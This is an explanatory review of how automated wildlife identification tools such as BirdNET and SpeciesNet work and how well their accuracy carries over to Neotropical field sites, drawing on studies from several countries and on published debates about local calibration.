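# Automated species identification in the Neotropics as a test of how AI tools transfer to regions with little training data

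## How software identifies species and what it is trained on

Automated species identification is the use of software to name the animals or plants in a photograph, video or sound recording. Ecologists turned to it because unattended equipment collects more material than people can review. Ahumada, Beery and colleagues (2024) note in *To crop or not to crop* that a single survey with automatic cameras can create millions of pictures, and sound recorders left running in a forest collect hours of audio. Software now does much of the sorting. SpeciesNet, a free model from Google, names mammals, birds and reptiles in pictures. BirdNET, a free program from the Cornell Lab of Ornithology and Chemnitz University of Technology, names birds from their sounds.

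Developers train species identification software by feeding examples that people have already labelled through a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers. The sound model in *MetaPerch* (Chasmai, Dumoulin and Hamer, 2026) has about 12 million of them. Training gradually adjusts these numbers until the network's outputs match the labels. Most of the examples come from North America and Europe, but many of the places where biologists most want help are in the Neotropics, the biogeographical region that covers Central and South America, the Caribbean and southern Mexico. People who test the tools disagree about how well they work there.

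### From camera trap to label

A camera trap is a weatherproof camera with a motion sensor. When something moves in front of it, it takes a picture or a rapid burst, and the animal may appear in only one or two frames of the burst. *Vision Transformers for Zero-Shot Clustering of Animal Images* (2026) reports that public collections contain many empty pictures labeled with a species because the whole burst received one label.

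Two models usually process the pictures in turn. The first is a detector, commonly MegaDetector, which began at Microsoft. Its developers trained it on millions of pictures from many wildlife projects. It draws a rectangle around each animal, person or vehicle and attaches a confidence score between 0 and 1, but it does not name species. *GreenCrossingAI* (2025) includes a remark by MegaDetector's creator, Dan Morris, that its main use is removing blank pictures from large surveys.

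The software then crops the picture to the rectangle, mostly to preserve detail. Classifiers accept small pictures of a fixed size. The one in *DeepForestVisionV2* (2026), a tool for African tropical forests, takes squares of 224 by 224 pixels. If a photograph is 2,048 pixels wide and an agouti, a rodent about the size of a cat, fills 200 of them, shrinking the whole photograph to 224 pixels reduces the agouti to a smudge 22 pixels wide. If the software crops the photograph first, the agouti fills the frame. Cropping also removes most of the background, which makes the classifier less dependent on where the camera stood, as *Towards Zero-Shot Camera Trap Image Categorization* (2024) points out.

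The classifier turns the crop into one raw number, z, for every label on its list. A common last step, the softmax function, converts the raw numbers into scores:

score of species k = e^(z of k) ÷ (the sum of e^z over every species on the list)

If the list contains only three wild cats, with raw numbers of 2 for ocelot, 1 for margay and 0 for jaguarundi, the scores are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The scores add up to 1 whatever the picture shows, so a house cat would also be scored as some mixture of these three species.

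SpeciesNet has some safeguards against wrong identifications. Google Research's *Where wild things roam* reports that SpeciesNet has 2,498 categories. These include whole groups such as the cat family as well as single species, and there is a label for blank pictures. According to *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026), the software also rules out species that do not occur in the country where the camera stood, and gives a genus, family or broader group when the evidence for a species is weak. A label such as "cat family" is safe, but it is of little use to someone counting margays.

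### From recorder to species list

Sound monitoring uses a small recorder on a timer instead of a camera. *A strongly annotated passive acoustic dataset for tropical bird monitoring* (Ruiz, Ulloa and colleagues, 2026) describes recorders in Colombia that were fixed to trees or posts about 1.5 metres above the ground. They were programmed to record one minute in every thirty, day and night, which gives 48 minutes of sound per recorder per day. The microphones are not aimed at anything in particular, so they pick up whatever sounds occur around them. Ecologists call the result a soundscape recording.

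The software converts sound into a spectrogram, a picture in which time runs from left to right, pitch runs from bottom to top, and brightness shows loudness. A whistled song appears as a thin line, and a chorus of cicadas as a thick band. The task then resembles image classification. BirdNET cuts a recording into 3-second windows and scores each species in each window. Version 2.4 covers more than 6,000 bird species and a few mammals and frogs. Google's Perch 2.0 works similarly, with 5-second windows and about 15,000 species, including insects and amphibians, according to *DeepForestSound* (2026).

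A window of forest sound often contains several species, so scores that must add up to 1 make little sense. For a window that may contain several birds, Ghani, Kalkman and colleagues (*Generalization in birdsong classification*, 2024) score each species separately with the sigmoid function, which converts a raw number z to 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)). Raw numbers of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.88, 0.73 and 0.50. BirdNET can likewise return no species, one or several for a single three-second window.

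The software discards detections that score below a set threshold. In the BirdNET team's guide, *Acoustic analysis with BirdNET and (almost) no coding*, Symes, Sugai and colleagues (2024) warn repeatedly that a score is not the probability that a detection is correct. They write that some species may be correctly identified at 0.25, while others are rarely identified correctly below 0.99. Converting scores into probabilities takes a separate step called calibration.

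The other setting is the range filter. The user enters the coordinates and the week, and BirdNET lists the likely species using eBird, the Cornell Lab's database of birdwatchers' checklists, which held 2 billion observations by January 2026 (Birding Wire, 2026). The user also chooses how likely a species must be to stay on the list. Funosas, Sebastián-González and colleagues (2026) used a threshold of 2% in *A global assessment of BirdNET performance*.

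Limiting BirdNET to a list of plausible species reduces false detections. A recorder on the Colombian schedule fills 960 windows a day, and BirdNET scores each one for 6,000 species, producing 5.76 million scores. If one score in ten thousand wrongly cleared the threshold, there would be 576 false detections a day from that recorder. With a list of 300 plausible species, the same error rate would give about 29. However, the filter also prevents BirdNET from reporting a bird that is present but missing from the list.

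The software outputs a table with one row per detection, giving the species, the time and the score. Ecologists usually reduce this to a list of species for the site.

### Counting the errors

To measure errors, somebody has to check a sample of the material by hand. Suppose an expert listens to an hour of forest sound and finds the whistle of a great tinamou, a ground-dwelling bird, in five of the windows. BirdNET returns six tinamou detections, with scores of 0.9 (right), 0.8 (right), 0.6 (wrong), 0.5 (right), 0.3 (wrong) and 0.2 (right). It misses the fifth whistle.

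Precision is the share of the detections that are correct. Recall is the share of the calls actually present that the tool detects. Both depend on the threshold:

| Threshold | Detections kept | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.57 |

F1 merges the two into one number, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and it is low whenever either of them is low. It treats both kinds of error as equally bad, which is rarely what an ecologist wants. The general formula has a weight, β:

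F = (1 + β²) × precision × recall ÷ (β² × precision + recall)

A β below 1 favours precision and a β above 1 favours recall. With β = 0.25, the ranking in the table reverses, and the threshold of 0.7 scores 0.92 while the threshold of 0.1 scores 0.67. The best threshold for a tool therefore depends on whether false positives or false negatives are more serious.

The area under the precision-recall curve measures a tool's performance without requiring a choice of threshold. To calculate it, researchers lower the threshold step by step, plot precision against recall at each point, and measure the area under the line. In the tinamou example, each correct detection adds 0.2 to recall, and precision at the four correct detections is 1, 1, 0.75 and 0.67. The area is 0.2 × (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0.67), or 0.68, where a perfect tool would reach 1. The whistle that the tool missed adds nothing. Papers do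 not all calculate this figure the same way. Funosas and colleagues, for instance, divide the area by the range of recall that the tool covers, so their values are not directly comparable with unadjusted ones.

Results also depend on what is counted. Funosas and colleagues score BirdNET both by individual vocalization and by site, where a species counts as found if BirdNET identifies it correctly once in all the recordings from that site. A tool can therefore miss most of the calls and still produce a decent species list. False detections are a worse problem, because a single one is enough to add an absent species to the list. All of these measures also assume the human labels are correct, and in that study one observer labelled each site.

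Which mistake does more harm depends on what the results are for. Funosas and colleagues argue that in most biodiversity research a false record is worse than a missed one, partly because occupancy models, which estimate how many sites a species uses, already allow for missed animals. A team looking for a rare bird, with time to check every candidate by ear, would rather accept false records than miss the bird. The uses Google Research lists are early warnings of population change, migration studies and population estimates for wildlife managers. Ruiz and colleagues' Colombian recordings come from monitoring that regulators require of oil and gas projects. *Parsing Birdsong with Deep Audio Embeddings* (2021) notes that too many detections in BirdNET data can inflate population estimates, which may hold back a species' protection. Missed detections can also harm a species, because range models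 fitted to sparse data underestimate habitat and planners then overlook places worth conserving, as El-Gabbas (2026) describes in *A Global, Taxon-Stratified, High-Resolution Sampling-Effort Dataset From GBIF*.

### Distribution shift

These measurements hold for the place and equipment that supplied the labelled sample. Distribution shift is any difference between the data used to train a model and the data it is later used on. Camera-trap pictures have become a reference case for it in machine learning, according to *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure*. Three forms of it matter here. Below, x is the input (a picture or a window of sound), y is the correct label, and P is how often something occurs.

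Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), differs between training and use, while the probability of each label given the input, P(y | x), stays the same. For example, an ocelot in dry Texan brush and an ocelot among wet Amazonian leaves have the same label but very different backgrounds, so a model that relied on the brush will be less accurate among the leaves. A different microphone or loud insect noise behind a familiar song causes the same problem in sound recordings.

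In label shift, the same species occur in different proportions, so P(y) changes, but the way each species looks or sounds, P(x | y), does not. For example, a dim night picture of a small deer might fit a red brocket, a deer of tropical forests, three times as well as it fits a young white-tailed deer. If the training collection held ten white-tailed deer for every brocket, the best guess is white-tailed deer, by 10 to 3. In a forest with ten brockets for every white-tailed deer, the best guess for the same picture is brocket, by 30 to 1.

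Label shift can also lower precision even when the tool treats each animal the same way. For example, a tool might detect 80% of a bird's calls and raise 10 false alarms a week. Where the bird calls 50 times a week, 40 of the tool's 50 detections are correct, a precision of 0.80. Where it calls 5 times a week, only 4 of 14 detections are correct, and precision drops to 0.29. Precision falls most for rare species, which are often the ones a survey is meant to find.

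An unlisted species is one that occurs at a site but is not among the model's possible outputs. BirdNET's list includes only a few frogs, so it cannot correctly identify most of the frogs that call at night in a tropical forest. At best it gives every listed species a low score, and at worst it reports a bird with high confidence. The share of bird species that are unlisted varies widely by region. Local experts working with Funosas and colleagues identified 482 bird species in recordings from Central and South America, and BirdNET's list lacks 7 of them, about 1%, the same share as in Europe. It lacks 16% of the species in the African recordings and 28% in those from Oceania. Unlisted species can therefore explain very little of any trouble BirdNET has with Neotropical birds.

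Real deployments mix these forms. A forest in Peru differs from a German garden in its background noise, its common birds and the species present at all, so a drop in performance between the two is not enough to tell which difference caused it.

### Where the training data come from

The largest open collection of bird sounds is Xeno-canto, a website where recordists share their recordings. It opened in 2005 with a focus on Neotropical birds and later widened its scope, according to Vellinga (2026) in *Bird sounds from around the world*. In 2021, *Parsing Birdsong with Deep Audio Embeddings* described Xeno-canto's coverage as strong in both South America and Europe and growing in Asia and Africa. It contrasted this with the recordings people submit through the BirdNET phone app, most of which came from the United States and Western Europe. In 2018 the organisers of BirdCLEF, an annual contest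 in bird sound recognition, drew 36,493 South American training recordings of 1,500 species from Xeno-canto, according to *Recognizing Birds from Sound* (2018). That is an average of 24 recordings per species, but many species had far fewer.

Xeno-canto supplies much of the training audio for today's models. Chasmai and colleagues train theirs on 18,174 hours of audio, about three quarters of it (13,555 hours) from Xeno-canto. The nature-observation app iNaturalist adds 3,077 hours, the Tierstimmenarchiv, an archive of animal sounds, adds 1,462, and a collection of general noises makes up the rest. They map where the recordings come from but don't give hours by region. BirdNET draws mainly on Xeno-canto and the Macaulay Library, the Cornell Lab's own archive. Its first version covered only European and North American species.

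The regional skew in training data is clearer outside birds. *InsectSet459* (2025) contains recordings of 459 insect species from iNaturalist and Xeno-canto. Most of the recordings come from Europe and North America, where most contributors probably live, and about half of the species have fewer than 25 recordings. Regional totals are also hard to find for images. Google trained SpeciesNet on more than 65 million images from organizations such as the Smithsonian and the Wildlife Conservation Society, according to PetaPixel's *Google Releases AI Model to Identify Wildlife Species in Trail Camera Images* (2025). Google has run the model since 2019 on Wildlife Insights, a platform for sharing camera-trap images, according to its article *How our open-source AI model SpeciesNet is helping to promote wildlife conservation*.

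The best regional numbers come from the Global Biodiversity Information Facility (GBIF), an international database of species records. Most of its entries are sightings with no sound file, so it is only indirectly a source of training data, but it shows where the observers are. El-Gabbas counts about 3.56 billion records in November 2025, of which he could use roughly 3 billion. He divides the world's land into squares of about one kilometre and finds that 95% of the usable records fall on 0.93% of the land. He also finds no records on 95% of the land. Europe and North America hold more than 70% of the records, according to Zabidi, Idris and Idris (2026), who cite a 2021 analysis for the figure in *SEABAD*. GBIF (2020) compared its regions and found the most records in Europe and North America but the most species in Latin America and the Caribbean.

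Species data now cover more of the world, but the growth is uneven. In *Understanding the adequacy and representativeness of species distribution data*, Hughes, Demirel and colleagues divide the world into five-kilometre squares and count those with at least one record. Between 2015 and 2025 the share rose from 44% to 66% in the Nearctic (roughly North America without its tropical south), from 13% to 47% in tropical Asia, and from 19% to 37% in Africa south of the Sahara. They single out the Neotropics for strong data growth among the world's centres of diversity. However, one record is very little data for a square, and 28% of the squares with any data have exactly one. Birds make up 64% of all GBIF records, and eBird alone supplies 48%, so the totals overstate coverage of other groups. BirdNET's range filter also uses eBird data, so sparse birdwatching in a region weakens the filter as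 well as GBIF's records.

### Recordings aimed at one bird

The number of hours recorded in each region doesn't show how the recordings were made. People who upload to Xeno-canto mostly make focal recordings, which means they hear a bird, point a microphone at it, and keep the good takes. Chasmai and colleagues describe such recordings as curated, clustered around human population centres and biased towards popular species. A recorder on a tree picks up the same bird from further away and at any angle, along with wind, rain and other animals' calls. In some projects, Zabidi and colleagues report, birds account for less than a tenth of the recorded sound, and tropical forests add overlapping choruses, cicadas and primates.

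Preparing the training data can widen the gap. Zabidi and colleagues built a collection of Southeast Asian bird sounds from Xeno-canto, using software that favoured the loudest three-second stretches of each recording because those most likely contain the bird. More than nine in ten of the chosen clips have one of Xeno-canto's top two quality ratings. This is a sensible way to get clean labels, but it also produces a collection of loud, close birds.

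Focal recordings and soundscapes also differ in their labels. A focal recording typically has one species name for the whole file, without the times at which the bird sings, and Ghani and colleagues point out that recordists often leave out species audible in the background. Training on such a file may teach a model that a clearly audible background bird is absent, which is a problem in soundscapes, where half the birds are in the background.

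Fully labelled soundscapes would solve much of this, but they take a lot of work to make. Ruiz and colleagues took ten seconds from each of a day's 48 recordings and joined them into a single eight-minute file. One of these files contains 125 marked calls from 22 species. Their Colombian collection contains 73.6 hours of sound and 168 named species. They list three others with Neotropical material: 34 hours from coffee farms in Colombia and Costa Rica, 21 hours from the Peruvian Amazon, and 6.7 hours from Colombia in a worldwide compilation. The four collections total about 135 hours, compared with the 18,174 hours of mostly focal recordings used for Chasmai and colleagues' model.

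Even these recordings are easier to analyze than typical field recordings. Ruiz and colleagues chose days with little background noise, and their annotators skipped faint or ambiguous calls, so a tool tested on the collection is not penalized for missing them. The four annotators, all experienced with Neotropical birdsong, identified the species in 6,702 of the 15,372 calls they marked.

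## The case that one worldwide model works after local checks

Some ecologists think that a model trained on other people's recordings from other places is already good enough for much tropical fieldwork, provided that someone first checks it on local sound. Sethi, Bick and colleagues make the fullest case for this in *Large-scale avian vocalization detection delivers reliable global biodiversity insights* (2024). Earlier projects that tracked mammals in the Serengeti or bats in London trained their own models on labelled local data, which takes time and expertise that many projects lack. Sethi and colleagues instead use BirdNET without retraining it. They ask an expert to listen to a sample of its detections for each species, set a separate threshold for each species at each site, and drop the species that fail. They call this "relatively fast yet essential local calibration".

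They claim that for many species in very different places, more than nine in ten of the remaining detections are correct, and that ecologists can use them to study when and where those species call. They don't claim that BirdNET finds every species at a site, or that anyone can trust it unchecked. De Araújo objected in *We must not fool ourselves* (2024) that it had found few Brazilian species and that most of those were birds of open country. They answered in *Reply to Araújo* (2024) that they had never set out to survey whole bird communities.

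### BirdNET in four countries

The recordings total 152,376 hours, about 17 years of sound. They come from temperate forests in Norway, tropical and subtropical forests in Taiwan, a mix of habitats on Costa Rica's Osa Peninsula, and the state of Pará in the Brazilian Amazon. Sethi and colleagues used the range filter and kept only detections that scored above 0.80, which left 627,995 detections of 379 species. They then dropped every species with 50 or fewer detections because that was too few to check. This removed 243 species but less than half a percent of the detections.

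For each remaining species in each country, an expert listened to 50 detections chosen at random and marked them right or wrong, which took 20 to 30 minutes per species. The team then tried thresholds from 0.80 to 0.99 and chose the lowest one that gave 90% precision.

| Country | Hours recorded | Species checked | Species above 90% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 76,746 | 57 | 43 (75%) |
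| Taiwan | 49,548 | 51 | 33 (65%) |
| Costa Rica | 25,305 | 19 | 19 (100%) |
| Brazil | 777 | 16 | 14 (88%) |

The paper's abstract reports that 109 of 136 species passed. Seven species were checked in two countries each, so there were 143 tests, and the pass rate is 76%.

BirdNET did better in the Neotropics than elsewhere on this measure: 33 of 35 species passed in Costa Rica and Brazil, against 76 of 108 in Norway and Taiwan. This doesn't show that BirdNET recognizes tropical birds better, because a species needed more than 50 detections above 0.80 to be checked, and very few Neotropical species had that many. Costa Rica supplied 33 times as many hours as Brazil but only three more species. Those that qualified include the Great Kiskadee and the Tropical Kingbird, which are common and noisy. Sethi and colleagues say that the birds BirdNET detected are a small part of the full community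 in all four places, especially Brazil and Costa Rica, and attribute this to gaps in the training data.

The 90% figures are also slightly inflated, because the team used the same 50 clips to choose the threshold and to measure precision. Even with a fixed threshold, if BirdNET's true precision for a bird is 85%, it will get 45 or more detections right in a sample of 50 about one time in five. Some of the 109 species that passed would probably fall a little short on a fresh sample. That matters little to an ecologist who can accept 85% precision, and it can't account for a species that scored 100%.

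### What ecologists can do with the detections

Sethi and colleagues used only species with more than 90% precision and more than 20 detections left after thresholding. In Brazil they plotted calls by hour of the day and found that the Pale-breasted Spinetail called most at dawn, the Blue-black Grassquit during the day and the Great Kiskadee at dusk. On the Osa Peninsula they compared six habitats, including pasture, mangrove and oil palm, and detected the Yellow-throated Toucan most often in old-growth and secondary forest. In Norway they followed the Willow Warbler north through the spring. In Taiwan they used two years of recordings to separate birds that come to breed, such as the Large Hawk-Cuckoo, from winter visitors and year-round residents.

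Ornithologists already knew these patterns, as the authors say, but the study showed that a model could recover them without retraining.

BirdNET's detections could show daily calling patterns even though the team never measured how many calls it missed, which they considered impractical on so much audio. A daily pattern depends on how the hours compare with one another, so missing the same share of calls every hour doesn't change it. Suppose a bird calls 100 times in the hour after dawn and 20 times in the hour around noon, and BirdNET detects 30% of the calls in both hours. It reports 30 and 6, which keeps the five-to-one ratio. But if the dawn chorus drowns out the bird and BirdNET detects only 10% of its dawn calls, it reports 10 and 6, and most of the dawn peak disappears. High precision doesn't prevent this. Comparisons between habitats can be distorted in the same way if one is noisier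 than another.

Part of the same team has since extended the method in Norway. In *National-scale acoustic monitoring of avian biodiversity and migration* (2026), Bick, Bakkestuen and colleagues analysed 37,429 hours of recordings from 28 recorders, made from April to June 2022. They required 80% precision to accept a species, instead of 90%, and 57 of the 67 species they checked passed, 30 of them with no errors in the sample. In Bergen they dated the arrival of the Common Chiffchaff to 23 April, the Willow Warbler to 4 May and the Spotted Flycatcher to 27 May, an order that fits what each bird eats and where it winters. They estimate that the Willow Warbler moved north at about 67 kilometres a day. Earlier work with ringed birds estimated that it flies south in autumn at 41 to 81 kilometres a day.

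Bick and colleagues compared the recorders with volunteers from the national breeding bird survey. On days when both were at work, the volunteers found one of these three species 42 times when the recorders had not, and the recorders found one 13 times when the volunteers had not. The recorders still produced far more observations in total because they ran every day. Bick and colleagues argue that precision matters more than recall for this kind of work, since people who use the results need to trust detections from remote places. They report that the 0.80 cut-off discarded 81% of BirdNET's detections, including every Willow Warbler detection in Finnmark, in the far north.

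### The sandpiper and the woodcock

Of the seven species that Sethi and colleagues checked in two countries, five had similar precision in both. These were the Blue-black Grassquit, the Great Kiskadee and the Tropical Kingbird in Brazil and Costa Rica, and the Barn Swallow and the Eurasian Curlew in Norway and Taiwan. For the other two, the Common Sandpiper and the Eurasian Woodcock, every Norwegian detection that the expert checked was correct, but precision in Taiwan was 7% for the sandpiper and 0% for the woodcock.

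All the Taiwanese detections scored above 0.80, and the range filter let both species through. An ecologist who validated BirdNET in Norway and then used the same settings in Taiwan would have reported woodcocks from recordings where the expert could confirm none. Sethi and colleagues suggest possible causes, including regional dialects, different microphones, background noise and different expert labellers, but they tested none of them. They conclude that users must measure the model's performance again for every new deployment.

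The sample is small, and no species appears in both a Neotropical dataset and one from Norway or Taiwan, which would be the most important comparison here. The results for the three birds show that BirdNET can perform consistently within the Neotropics, at least for common species, but they don't show whether precision measured in Europe carries over to Brazil.

### A check on home ground

Local checks matter even where BirdNET has plenty of training data. For *BirdNET can be as good as experts for acoustic bird monitoring* (2025), Fairbairn, Burmeister and colleagues used one recorder on the roof of a Munich housing complex to record one minute in ten around sunrise, on 30 days between June and October 2021. Two experts reviewed all 930 minutes and found 23 species. With its default threshold of 0.1 and the range filter set to the right week, BirdNET found all 23 but also reported 70 species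 that the experts had not, giving a precision of 0.25 and an F1 of 0.40.

The team tried 1,944 combinations of settings. The best one for the whole set of recordings used a threshold of 0.8 and raised BirdNET's sensitivity to faint sounds. With these settings, BirdNET identified 20 species, 18 of them on the experts' list, and missed five, for an F1 of 0.84. The experts rechecked the two extra species and found that they had missed one themselves, a Song Thrush, whose 14 detections were all correct. Lowering the threshold to 0.54 would have recovered three of the five missing species but added nine false ones. Fairbairn and colleagues say that ignoring species detected only once, and listening to the recordings of those detected ten times or fewer, could remove most of the false species.

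The agreement was much weaker when the team compared the species lists minute by minute, with a best F1 of 0.62. Longer periods give better agreement because a bird that BirdNET misses in one minute usually sings again in another. The researchers picked the best of 1,944 settings on the same recordings they used for scoring, so 0.84 is close to a best case. They also note that a single site in a southern German city may not represent other places.

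### Wrens and wading birds in the Pantanal

Apart from the work of Sethi and colleagues, most of the Neotropical evidence comes from studies of a few species at a time. Two of these studies come from one area of the Pantanal, a vast seasonal wetland in Brazil. The researchers chose birds that are common there and already on BirdNET's list, so these are favourable cases.

Amorós-Ausina, Schuchmann and colleagues recorded the first 15 minutes of every hour for a year at five stations, for *Living Together, Singing Together* (2024). They checked 450 detections for each of three wrens, 50 from each tenth of the score range from 0.1 upwards. The share that was correct varied with the score:

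| Score | Moustached Wren | Buff-breasted Wren | Thrush-like Wren |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1–0.3 | 60% | 42% | 47% |
| 0.3–0.5 | 66% | 66% | 85% |
| 0.5–0.7 | 87% | 87% | 98% |
| Above 0.7 | 75% | 99% | 99% |
| All 450 | 72% | 76% | 84% |

The paper compares the average of the bottom row, 77.6%, with the 79.0% that BirdNET's developers reported for 984 European and North American species. The wren figure is inflated because sampling equally from each score band gives high scores more weight than they have in BirdNET's real output, where most scores are usually low. Without a score threshold, precision for the Buff-breasted Wren could be closer to 42% than to 76%.

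The table is more useful for choosing thresholds. Amorós-Ausina and colleagues fitted a curve, called a logistic regression, that gives the chance that a detection is correct:

chance of being correct = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(α + β × x))), where x = ln(score ÷ (1 − score))

The numbers α and β come from the checked detections. Setting the chance that a detection is correct to 0.9 and solving for the score gives the threshold, which was 0.428 for the Thrush-like Wren and 0.603 for the Buff-breasted Wren. The Moustached Wren had no usable threshold because precision dropped again at the highest scores, so the authors left it out of the rest of the study. The other two species sang most in the hours after sunrise and between March and June. Nobody had described the Thrush-like Wren's daily singing pattern before.

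Both thresholds are well below the 0.80 minimum that Sethi and colleagues used. Between 0.5 and 0.7, 98% of the Thrush-like Wren detections were correct, and that minimum would discard them all. Some of the species that never reached 50 detections in Brazil and Costa Rica may have fallen short for the same reason.

The second study, *Diel and Annual Patterns of Vocal Activity of Three Neotropical Wetland Birds* (2025), by Pérez-Granados and Schuchmann, also measured how often BirdNET missed birds that were present. A person checked 200 recordings of 15 minutes each for three species. BirdNET found the Green Ibis in 28 of the 34 recordings that contained it, the Limpkin in 26 of 31 and the Sunbittern in 24 of 26. The recordings it missed mostly had few calls or distant birds. Pérez-Granados and Schuchmann point out that 15 minutes gives BirdNET many chances to detect a call, so shorter recordings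 would have lowered these figures. Half of the 200 recordings also came from the early mornings of March to June, when the birds were most likely to call.

To measure precision, the authors drew 1,000 detections per species at random from the whole output, so the results, unlike those for the wrens, show what a user would get at the default threshold. Precision was 83.1% for the Green Ibis, 77.6% for the Limpkin and 97.9% for the Sunbittern. All three have simple, distinctive calls, which the authors think helped. For a 95% chance that a detection is correct, they set the threshold at 0.440 for the ibis and 0.310 for the Limpkin, although the paper's equations give these two numbers the other way round. More than half of the Limpkin and Sunbittern calls fell between March and May, as the floods begin to recede, and the authors infer that the birds breed then to keep their nests clear of the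 water.

### Forest birds in Peru

In *Combining acoustic survey and citizen science data yields enhanced species distribution models* (2025), Rumelt, Mere Roncal and colleagues used BirdNET at a forest research station in the Peruvian Amazon, where about 600 bird species occur. They picked five birds of the forest floor and understorey (two antthrushes, two antbirds and an antpitta) that are hard to see but common in the area, with loud, simple songs. They combined the BirdNET detections with eBird checklists to map where each species lives. These maps predicted the birds' habitat preferences inside intact forest better than maps built from eBird alone.

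Rumelt and colleagues set their thresholds more carefully than the researchers in any of the other studies did. They checked detections from every ten-metre band of elevation, because only the low ground floods and its birds differ from those on the high ground. For all five species, the model that best predicted whether a detection was correct used the site's elevation as well as BirdNET's score. The same score could therefore imply a different chance of being correct at two recorders on one trail system. They also set separate thresholds for 2019–2020 and 2024, because some of the recorders were different and gold mining along the river may have made some sites noisier.

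## The case that accuracy does not carry over to new places

For Sethi and colleagues, a local check makes a worldwide model usable. O'Shea-Wheller and Murray (2026) go further in *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis*, arguing that a local check is the only real evidence of how a model will do in a new place, and that published accuracy figures can't replace it. Their article is a short opinion piece about image models in PLOS Biology. It contains no new measurements, so it relies on reasoning and the experiments it cites.

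### What a benchmark score assumes

Developers usually train a model on some of their labelled pictures and report how well it does on the rest. O'Shea-Wheller and Murray accept that these benchmark scores are useful for comparing model designs, but they object when a developer offers the score as evidence that the model will work elsewhere. That inference is valid only if the test pictures vary in the same way as the pictures the model will be used on. Otherwise, there is no reason to expect the error rates to match.

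They think this assumption can hold in tightly constrained tasks. A fixed camera photographing identical parts on a conveyor belt might come close. A camera trap doesn't, because the animal's distance and angle, the background and the other species present can combine in more ways than any test set could cover, so every new site brings some variation that the test pictures lacked. They conclude that most, if not all, current measures of transferability are severely misleading outside constrained tasks.

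They also reject the idea that a model shown enough pictures of an animal will grasp the concept of that animal, as a person does. They argue that it learns only the range of appearances in its training pictures. In the University of Exeter's *Wildlife imaging shows that AI models aren’t as smart as we think*, O'Shea-Wheller gives the example of a model trained on stock photographs of cats. It will recognise cats in other stock photographs, but this is little evidence that it can find cats in the wild.

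They propose two remedies. Researchers who publish an accuracy figure should also publish the test pictures, the conditions under which they expect the figure to hold, and the caveats, so that users can compare those pictures with their own. Researchers should also link to a preview tool, a web page that runs the model on pictures that users upload. Sites that host open models, such as Hugging Face, already offer these tools. An ecologist could then measure the model's errors on local pictures before adopting it, although someone would still have to label them.

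The argument shows that a benchmark score can't guarantee accuracy elsewhere, but it takes experiments to measure how much accuracy models lose. A test set that leaves out most of the world's backgrounds can still give roughly the right error rate if backgrounds have little effect on the model's predictions.

### The same animals at other cameras

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, designed an experiment in which little changed except the camera. They used 57,868 pictures from 20 camera traps in the American Southwest, sorted into 15 animal classes such as bobcat, coyote and bird. They trained a classifier on pictures from ten of the cameras on even-numbered days, then tested it on pictures from the same cameras on odd-numbered days and on pictures from nine cameras it had never seen. They used pictures from the remaining camera to help decide when to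 stop training.

| Input to the classifier | Error at training cameras | Error at new cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Picture cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |
| Cropped, most confident answer in each burst | 7.1% | 15.8% |

The error rate more than doubled in all three comparisons. Cropping cut the gap from 22 percentage points to 11, but the classifier was still about 2.4 times as likely to be wrong at a new camera.

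Beery and colleagues found a similar mix of species at the two sets of cameras, so label shift probably didn't cause the drop in accuracy. Training on more pictures from the same cameras hardly helped. Accuracy on cropped pictures from new cameras was 80.6% with a quarter of the training pictures, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. Accuracy also stayed about the same when they went from two training cameras to ten, although they expected the gap to narrow with far more than ten. They estimate that a species needs about 10,000 training examples to reach the error rate at new cameras that 500 examples give at the training cameras. This estimate is rough because the fitted lines behind it explain only about a quarter of the variation between species.

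Finding an animal carried over to new cameras much better than naming it. On single pictures, separately trained detectors scored about 77% at the training cameras and 71% at new ones, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve. When the detector could use the most confident box in each burst of pictures, it scored about 85% at both.

The classifier sometimes gave wrong labels high confidence scores. In one burst, it labelled a bobcat "cat" in all three pictures, with an average confidence of 0.82. In the Exeter statement, Murray describes this kind of error, in which a tool is "not working well, but seems very confident in its conclusions".

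This was a mild shift, because the species and region were the same and only the camera locations were new. If a model is trained in Texas and used in the Amazon, the vegetation and animals are different too. However, Beery and colleagues had only ten training cameras and a 2018 network, and current tools train on far more cameras.

### One American model on seven outside datasets

O'Shea-Wheller and Murray cite a fall in accuracy from about 97% to about 36%, taken from *Improving the accessibility and transferability of machine learning algorithms* by Tabak, Norouzzadeh and colleagues (2020), who tried to make accuracy carry over to new places by training on varied pictures. They gathered 6.3 million camera-trap pictures from 18 studies in ten US states. Because about half of these were of cattle, they capped each species at 100,000 pictures per location, which left 2.98 million. They trained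 one model to name 58 species or groups and to recognise empty pictures, and a second model only to separate empty pictures from those with an animal.

Tabak and colleagues held back a random tenth of the pictures for testing. On these the species model was right 96.8% of the time and the empty-picture model 97.3%. A random split makes for an easy test, since the held-back pictures come from the same 18 studies as the training pictures and often, presumably, from the same cameras. They then ran the models on seven datasets from elsewhere:

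| Dataset | Task | Pictures | Accuracy | Right answer in top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saskatchewan, Canada | Species | 5,200 | 91.3% | 93.8% |
| Caltech Camera Traps, USA | Species | 218,147 | 56.2% | 74.4% |
| ENA24, North America | Species | 5,285 | 50.7% | 64.9% |
| Missouri, USA | Species | 5,008 | 36.3% | 65.2% |
| Serengeti, Tanzania | Empty or animal | 104,651 | 94.1% | – |
| Wellington, New Zealand | Empty or animal | 266,966 | 93.9% | – |
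| Karoo, South Africa | Empty or animal | 38,101 | 90.6% | – |

O'Shea-Wheller and Murray correctly write that accuracy fell "as low as" 36%, but the results varied more than that suggests. The species model lost about 5 points in Saskatchewan and 60 in Missouri. The Caltech result may be the most informative of the four, because it comes from over 200,000 pictures taken by the project that supplied Beery and colleagues' cameras. There the model was right a little more than half the time. Distance did not predict accuracy well, since the best result came from another country and the worst from a state in the middle of the country where the model was trained.

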